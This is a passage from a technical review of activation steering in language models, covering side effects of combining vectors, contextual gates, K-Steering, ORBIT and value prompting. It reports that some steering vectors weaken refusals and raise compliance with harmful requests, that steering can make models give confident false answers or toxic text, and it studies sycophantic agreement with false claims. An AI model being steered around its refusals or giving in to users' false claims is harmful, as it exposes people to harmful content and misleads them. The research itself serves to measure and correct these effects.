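The two vectors are at right angles, yet each has a side effect as large as its intended effect, and the side effects have opposite signs. The last row is still the exact sum of the first two. A side effect depends on the angle between one behaviour's steering vector and the direction that determines the *other* behaviour, which may differ from that behaviour's own steering vector.

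In the experiments, scores changed almost linearly with steering strength, as we would expect if this picture were roughly right. Ong and colleagues could also predict many side effects without steering. They used unsteered text to estimate how a change at one layer carries forward to a later layer, then applied probes for the other behaviours there. For the side effects they flagged as large, this method predicted the right sign 68% to 78% of the time. They did not add two vectors together, so they did not directly test whether the effects sum.

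### Overlap and later processing

A side effect can come from something extra in the vector or from what later layers do with the intended part. Suppose an honesty vector contains an amount x of honesty and an amount y of something else, and adding it changes the model's tact by

−2y − x²

The first term comes from overlap, because the vector contains a component that affects tact directly. The second comes from nonlinear processing of honesty itself. With x = 1 and y = 0.5, tact falls by 2. Removing that component leaves x at 1 and reduces the fall in tact to 1.

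Setting y to −0.5 would cancel the rest, but only at one strength. At half that strength, tact would rise by 0.25, and at double it, tact would fall by 2. A linear correction can remove an overlap at every strength, but it can offset a nonlinear effect only at the strength the researcher chose it for.

This difference affects how researchers should look for side effects. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) defines damage as the average squared change along other features' directions, which measures overlap at the steered layer. *OPIUM* (2026) instead adjusts the steering vector so that a second behavior's representation at a later layer stays close to what it is in the unsteered model. This comparison therefore includes how the layers in between transform the vector.

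### Removing the unwanted part

Researchers have tested linear correction mainly on refusals, because steering toward other behaviours can make a model comply with more harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in six models in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. In the kind of test where the effect was clearest, a steering vector's cosine with a refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the effect in five of the models. This suggests that overlap between the two directions causes the side effect.

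But removing the overlap typically reduced the side effect by only 15% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggested that the vector may also overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers may recreate the removed component. Ong and colleagues tested many more behaviors and found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusals. The strong correlation may therefore depend on the models and requests.

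Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for a better direction to remove. They used the same projection as Widdows's rule for negation, but learned the direction from the model's behavior rather than using a known refusal direction. They chose it to restore refusals of harmful requests while preserving the vector's intended effect, without adding refusals of harmless requests. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests, averaged over three steered behaviors and several kinds of request.

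| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Known direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction eliminated the side effect in both Qwen models and most of it in Llama. The corrected vectors kept on average 88% of the originals' intended effect in the larger Qwen model, and had slightly more effect than the originals in the other two models. In a test on one behaviour, removing two directions instead of one cut the intended effect by more than half, and removing four or eight was no better than removing one.

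Results at different steering strengths give the best evidence that overlap was the main cause. Li and Kasneci learned the direction at strengths of 0.5 or less and tested the corrected vectors at up to 1.5. Compliance never rose more than 5 percentage points above the unsteered level. If most of the side effect had grown with the square of the strength, it should have returned when the strength tripled. The known refusal direction may have been a poor estimate of the part that caused the side effect.

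However, the corrected vectors took both Qwen models below their unsteered rates, the smaller one by almost 9 percentage points. A vector with no effect on refusals would have left those rates unchanged, so what remained of these vectors must have strengthened refusals. The method rewarded this, so its success doesn't prove that the original vectors affected refusals only through one distinct part that weakened them. The method also depended on its constraints, without which it raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests by about 50 percentage points.

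### Taking sycophancy apart

Sometimes no correction is necessary, even for behaviours that look alike. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed separate difference-in-means vectors for genuine agreement with true claims, sycophantic agreement with false ones, and exaggerated praise of the user. They used arithmetic and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, for example, a model that agrees is being sycophantic, whether or not it also praises the user.

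The table shows how many percentage points each vector changed its own behavior and the more affected of the other two, averaged over layers.

| Steered behavior | Qwen3-30B, target | Qwen3-30B, side effect | Llama-3.1-8B, target | Llama-3.1-8B, side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

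This is close to what would happen if the behaviors were separate parts of a sum, but the test could not detect every side effect. Before steering, the models almost never agreed with false claims and nearly always agreed with true ones, so a praise vector had no room to lower agreement with false claims or raise agreement with true ones. On harder questions, where about half of Qwen's answers agreed with a user's misinformation, the behaviors were less separate. The sycophantic-agreement vector still changed its target 4.5 times as much as any other behavior, and the genuine-agreement vector changed its target 2.9 times as much.

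The side effects of steering also depend on the layer from which the vector is extracted. In Qwen's early layers, the vectors for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine of about 0.99, so either one was a vector for agreement in general. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The praise vector stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. A researcher who extracted a vector from too early a layer could conclude that reducing sycophancy always makes a model less willing to agree with the truth.

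Other behaviours related to sycophancy are harder to separate. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examines how often models abandon a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason, and how often they correct a wrong answer when given evidence. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to resist unsupported objections on a fact-checking task reduced abandonment of correct answers by 33 percentage points, but also reduced correction of wrong answers by 49 to 54 points. Training the model both to resist unsupported objections and to accept evidence avoided this loss, though similar trade-offs persisted in other models and tasks.

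Steering produced the same kind of trade-off. The vectors for the two behaviours pointed in partly similar directions, and making them perpendicular helped only modestly and only in some models. Vennemeyer and colleagues may have found a different result because their models could agree with a true claim just by repeating an answer they already had. Both behaviours that Ma and colleagues studied require a model to give up its own answer, so they may share a component for changing answers.

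A label such as "sycophancy" can therefore cover some behaviours that are easy to separate and others that are not. Suppose sycophantic agreement is represented by the vector (1, 0) and praise by (0, 1). A vector computed from equal numbers of examples of each is (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it reduces both. Vennemeyer and colleagues give much the same explanation for why earlier sycophancy vectors worked. A researcher who counts praise as sycophancy would call the reduction in both a success, while one who counts only false agreement would report an unwanted loss of praise. The measured entanglement therefore depends partly on how researchers define the behaviours.

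"Honesty" may cover several behaviours, including stating facts correctly, admitting doubt and giving unwelcome criticism. If a vector computed from a mixture of these makes a model less tactful, the criticism examples could be responsible for most of the loss. Before concluding that honesty and tact conflict inside the model, a researcher could compute a separate vector for each behaviour and measure its effect on tact.

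## Steering methods that adjust to context and to one another

A researcher with a clean vector for each behavior still has to decide how much of each to add. An honesty vector strong enough to correct a flattering reply may be too strong for a reply that was already frank. Adding a second vector also changes the hidden states that the researcher tuned the first one for. Several newer methods adjust the strength or direction of steering based on the hidden state.

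### How a gate sets the strength

A gate calculates the steering strength from the current hidden state:

α = w·h + b

h' = h + αd

Here d is a fixed direction of length 1, and training sets the weights w and the number b. The formula for α is the same as a linear probe's, but its output sets the steering strength.

Suppose d·h measures how honest a reply is, and three replies score 3, 1 and 0. Constant-strength steering with α = 2 adds 2 to each score, giving 5, 3 and 2. A gate with w = −d and b = 3 instead adds 0, 2 and 3, so all three end at 3. With b = 0, the gate removes the component along d, which is Widdows's projection rule.

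Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, trained a gate for each behavior at every layer. Each steering direction was the difference between the mean activations on 900 examples with the behavior and 900 without. Training adjusted only the gates' parameters, w and b, to make the steered model give higher probability to texts showing the behavior, and sixty such texts were enough. A penalty kept the steering strengths near the best constant strength, because training could otherwise produce gates that hardly steered at all.

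To combine two behaviors, they added both gated vectors at every layer:

h' = h + (w₁·h + b₁)d₁ + (w₂·h + b₂)d₂

### Why separately trained gates don't fit together

Both gates in a layer take the same hidden state as input, before that layer adds either vector. But earlier layers have already added both vectors, so each gate receives hidden states that did not occur when the researchers trained it without the other.

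For example, suppose an honesty gate has w = (−1, 0) and b = 3. During training, it receives the hidden state (1, 0) and outputs a strength of 2. If kindness steering in an earlier layer adds (1, 1), the gate receives (2, 1) and outputs a strength of 1. This halves the honesty steering even if the reply has become kinder but no more honest.

Training the gates together can correct this. With w = (−1, 1), the honesty gate gives a strength of 2 in both cases, because the second number now cancels the effect of kindness on the first. Gurgurov and colleagues started with the separately trained gates and continued training with both interventions active. They also tried a sequential version that keeps the first gate fixed and trains only the second.

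### Languages combined with behaviors

The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They tested 126 pairs of targets, each combining one of nine languages with one of 14 behaviors, such as formal, humorous, truthful or biased answers. The score is the harmonic mean of success at each target and, for most behaviors, the relevance of the answer.

| Method | One target | Language and behavior |
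|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 80.3 | 72.4 |
| Constant-strength addition | 74.8 | 49.6 |
| Separately trained gates | 84.1 | 64.8 |
| Second gate trained to fit the first | – | 78.3 |
| Jointly trained gates | – | 82.5 |

Because the score is a harmonic mean, some decline is unavoidable with two targets, but adding vectors at constant strength lost 25 points, while prompting lost only 8. Separate gates recovered 15 points, and training the gates together added another 18. Adjusting to the input and adjusting to the other intervention therefore seem to matter about equally.

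The comparison does not include a pair of constant strengths tuned together, which would be a useful control. Gurgurov and colleagues chose each constant strength for one target alone and applied it at every layer, although Kang and colleagues had found that untrained addition did better at selected layers. Some of the 33-point gain from joint gates may therefore come from retuning. Gurgurov and colleagues also trained the gates on example answers, most of them written by a larger model, but did not use these answers for constant-strength steering.

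Part of the joint gates' advantage over prompting comes from two of the 14 behaviors, complying with harmful requests and writing toxic text, which models tend to refuse when prompted. Leaving these two out reduces the gap in Llama-3.1-8B from 20 points to about 10. In a test limited to style, prompting outscored the joint gates 79 to 68 on questions in seven languages absent from gate training.

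Truthfulness and bias are the targets closest to value concepts. The table shows their scores in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the nine languages.

| Behavior | Prompt | Constant strength | Separate gates | Joint gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | 62 | 42 | 67 | 81 |
| Confident false answers | 73 | 59 | 79 | 92 |
| Answers without stereotypes | 88 | 10 | 81 | 96 |

Joint gates clearly help here, including when the goal is to make the model deceive. However, an answer counts as "truthful" if it agrees with a reference answer, so the first row measures correctness more than honesty. Each value-related target was combined only with a language, or with a language and a style, so the result may not carry over to a pair of value concepts like honesty and kindness.

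However, the gates did worse than constant-strength steering when the only target was informal writing, averaging 15 across the nine models compared with 48.

### Loss of general knowledge

Combined steering toward attributes such as German or formality can impair a model's knowledge of unrelated subjects such as science. Gurgurov and colleagues gave two Llama models four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning while steering the models toward four of the pairs.

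| Steering | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| Constant strength, one target | 62.3% |
| Gate, one target | 68.1% |
| Constant strength, two targets | 41.6% |
| Joint gates, two targets | 63.9% |
| Constant strength, three targets | 39.2% |
| Joint gates, three targets | 61.2% |

In the larger model, steering toward two targets at constant strength reduced accuracy to the level of guessing on some tests. On one test with four options per question, accuracy fell from 63% to 25%. The researchers compared only the model's scores for the answer letters, so it could not fail simply by replying in the wrong language or style. Joint gates prevented most of the loss in accuracy.

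### Where addition fails

The successful method still adds one fixed direction for each target in a single layer, just as constant-strength steering does. These directions were therefore useful, and much of the failure of constant-strength steering came from adding them in the wrong amounts.

This is compatible with perfect addition in the hidden state, because even if honesty is a separate part of a sum, the step needed to reach a given level depends on how much is already there. The benefit of joint training is harder to reconcile with the claim that *effects* add, because it shows that the best strength for one vector depends on the other intervention.

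Gates make steering more like applying the matrices that linguists proposed for adjectives. A pair of gates multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector, as we can see by collecting the terms that contain h. A single gate with d = (0, 1), w = (0, −1) and b = 0 turns (5, 4) and (5, 9) into (5, 0), just as the matrix for "fake" did to the pistol and the cannon.

Adjusting the strength of each direction can also compensate for an interaction. In the first section's example, the honest and harsh state was at (3, 7), which the plain sum missed. Starting from the neutral state (1, 1), adding 0.18 of the honesty step (3, 1) and 1.45 of the harshness step (1, 4) gives (3, 7). This works because these two directions can reach every point in two dimensions. A real hidden state has many more dimensions, so the interaction might be perpendicular to both directions, and then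 no choice of strengths in that layer could produce it.

Measurements of the models' hidden states fit the idea that constant strengths add the wrong amounts. Gurgurov and colleagues used a prompted model as a reference and measured how far the other models' hidden states were from it along the steering directions. For combined targets, constant strengths increased the average distance from 8.9 without steering to 10.6, while joint gates reduced it to 4.4.

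However, the strengths became harder to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, two separately trained gates had the same sign 71% of the time, but jointly trained gates did only 39% of the time. When the signs differ, one gate is subtracting the vector for a behavior the researcher wants, so a gate's output can't be read as the amount of that behavior in the reply.

### Gates for false claims and user pressure

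Separate gates can work when they don't depend on each other's effects. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, combined one direction against unsupported claims with another against giving in to the user. In simplified form,

h' = h + a₁g₁d₁ + a₂g₂d₂

where a₁ and a₂ are fixed strengths. The gates g₁ and g₂ range from 0 to 1 and depend on whether the user's latest message contains a false claim or applies pressure. If both are 0, the model runs unchanged. In one example, a user insisted that a record listed the wrong hospital department and demanded agreement. The gates gave 0.91 and 0.88, and the model kept to the record.

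These gates respond to the user's message, so one intervention is less likely to interfere with the other's gate. The two directions also acted on largely different attention heads. Tripathi and colleagues tested a medical model with 4 billion parameters in 600 conversations with repeated pressure. The unsteered model gave in 570 times, and the steered model held out longer in 551 of those cases. Holding out longer is a weaker result than never giving in, but this test comes closer to combining aspects of honesty than pairing truthfulness with German does.

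### Following a classifier's gradient

A gate changes only the strength of a fixed direction. K-Steering, from Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, lets the direction change as well. The researchers train a small neural network to give a hidden state a score for each of several attributes. While the language model runs, they calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small step raises the desired scores fastest, and move the hidden state along it:

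h' = h + α × gradient of (average desired score − average undesired score)

If the classifier were linear, the gradient would be the same for every input, and the method would reduce to steering with a probe's weights at constant strength. With a nonlinear classifier, the gradient depends on the hidden state. For example, if the score is h₁ × h₂, its gradient is (h₂, h₁). At (3, 1) the gradient is (1, 3), so the step mostly increases h₂, the smaller of the two numbers.

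Oozeer and colleagues tested combinations of up to three tones or debate styles at one layer. They used a separate classifier at the last layer to measure how much steering raised the probabilities of the target attributes. K-Steering beat constant-strength addition in 14 of 15 comparisons. For instance, with two tones in OLMo 2, the average increase was 0.21 for K-Steering and 0.13 for addition.

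The classifier used for evaluation had the same design as the one that supplied the gradients, which may have favored K-Steering. When a language model judged the text, K-Steering did better in 10 of 15 cases. Neither method was clearly better in six tests where the researchers applied each at every layer to steer toward one debate style and away from another.

In the comparison by Gurgurov and colleagues, K-Steering averaged 43.2 on pairs of language and behavior, compared with 49.6 for constant-strength addition. But they describe their version's classifier as linear, so it may have lacked the nonlinearity that was supposed to help, which makes their result weak evidence against the nonlinear method.

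The original experiments tested bias, refusal and toxicity only one at a time. K-Steering raised the classifier's measure of bias by 0.52, compared with 0.36 for addition, but this doesn't show that following a gradient helps to combine values.

### Rotating instead of adding

Ghasemi and colleagues developed ORBIT to avoid lengthening the hidden state. For each trait, they take the difference in means and the main direction of the remaining variation. The directions for all the target traits together define a shared subspace. At each token, ORBIT rotates only the part of the hidden state that lies inside this subspace.

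The rotation is toward the traits that the hidden state opposes. If dₖ is the direction for trait k, its gate is

gₖ = max(0, −h·dₖ)

and the target direction is the sum of the dₖ weighted by their gates. Suppose the part inside the subspace is (−3, −4), with one trait along each axis. The gates are 3 and 4, so the target direction is (0.6, 0.8). Turning the vector toward it without changing its length of 5 gives (3, 4).

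The published algorithm may have a weakness when a state already has one trait. For (3, −4), the gates are 0 and 4, so the algorithm would produce (0, 5), which gains the second trait but loses the first. Ghasemi and colleagues mention that the rotation may be confined to a single trait's plane in such cases, which would keep the first trait.

When no trait is opposed, the hidden state does not change. An optional step adds a small vector after the rotation, because rotating a very short component has little effect.

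ORBIT did better than plain sums on the value-like traits, such as deception and empathy, where plain sums had done poorly. For combinations of three traits, it raised the average score by 1.4 to 2.0 points out of 10, depending on the model, compared with 0.4 or less for a plain sum. The texts were about as coherent as those produced with the sum, or slightly more so, but the average scores stayed below 4. For combinations of three conversational tones, the plain sum was slightly better in two of the three models.

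Another difference in these tests was that ORBIT rotated the hidden state at every layer, while the researchers added vectors at only a few. When Gurgurov and colleagues added vectors at constant strength at every layer, the two methods scored almost the same, 49.6 for addition and 48.2 for ORBIT.

That low average probably reflects the languages more than the behaviors. With the same behaviors, ORBIT scored 77.9 when the target language was English, above prompting and constant-strength addition, but only 22.4 when it was Arabic. So ORBIT might still be useful for combining values in one language, but the evidence for this comes from a single set of traits.

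### Asking for values in a prompt

A prompt can also specify different strengths for several values. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) told ten models to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. They tested 32 values, rights and duties. Another model scored each answer from −10 to 10 by ranking it among texts of known intensity.

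Pairs of similar values combined almost additively. When the prompt asked for one value strongly and the other slightly, their scores shifted in roughly that proportion, and swapping the requests swapped the shifts. Opposed values interfered with each other. When the prompt asked for strong rejection of both, one score often fell sharply while the other fell less or rose slightly.

Kim and colleagues then used prompts that addressed five values at once, requesting one strongly and two slightly, and rejecting one slightly and one strongly. The strongly requested value dominated the answer. Requests to reject a value mostly weakened it without reversing it. A strong request for universalism could pull benevolence back toward neutral even when the prompt strongly rejected benevolence.

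These experiments added no vectors, so vector addition cannot be the only reason values are hard to combine. A short answer may not have room for two opposed values, or models may have learned from people's writing which values go together. Better steering vectors would not remove either limit. The success with similar values also shows that a model's *behavior* can be close to additive on a suitable scale.

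How well prompting works depends on the model. Phi-4 and Claude 4 changed little, especially when asked to reject values such as benevolence, while Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 changed a lot in both directions. Kim and colleagues also tried steering through hidden states, which gave limited control.

### Costs and evidence

Prompting is the only one of these methods that works without access to the model's hidden states.

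| Method | Data and training | Cost while running | Evidence closest to values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None | A slightly longer prompt | Two to five values at once |
| Constant-strength addition | Contrasting examples; a search for strengths | Very small | Pairs of values and traits |
| Joint gates | Contrasting examples and about 80 example answers per behavior; training for each combination | Small | Truthfulness or bias with a language |
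| K-Steering | Labeled examples of every attribute; a classifier to retrain when the set changes | A forward and backward pass through the classifier at each step | Bias and toxicity, one at a time |
| ORBIT | Contrasting examples; no training, but an optional strength to tune | Small calculations twice in every layer | Up to three traits, including deception and empathy |

Oozeer and colleagues estimate that K-Steering takes several orders of magnitude more computation than adding a vector. Their estimate covers only the intervention, not the much larger amount of computation needed to run the language model.

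Gates are quick to train. On one A100 graphics processor, training took about four minutes for a single gate and four and a half for a joint pair, not counting the search for good training settings. But each combination of values needs its own joint gates. Twenty values form 190 pairs, which would take about 14 hours to train, and 1,140 combinations of three. Joint training therefore loses part of the advantage that plain addition was expected to have, which was that any values could be combined without further work.

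Suitable examples could be harder to obtain than computing time. The joint objective calls for example answers that show all the target behaviors, so honesty and kindness gates would ideally be trained together on replies that are both honest and kind. A researcher with enough of those replies could subtract the average activation for neutral replies from the average for these, which would give a single vector for the combination that already includes the interaction. Comparing that vector with joint gates would show whether the gates are worth the extra training.
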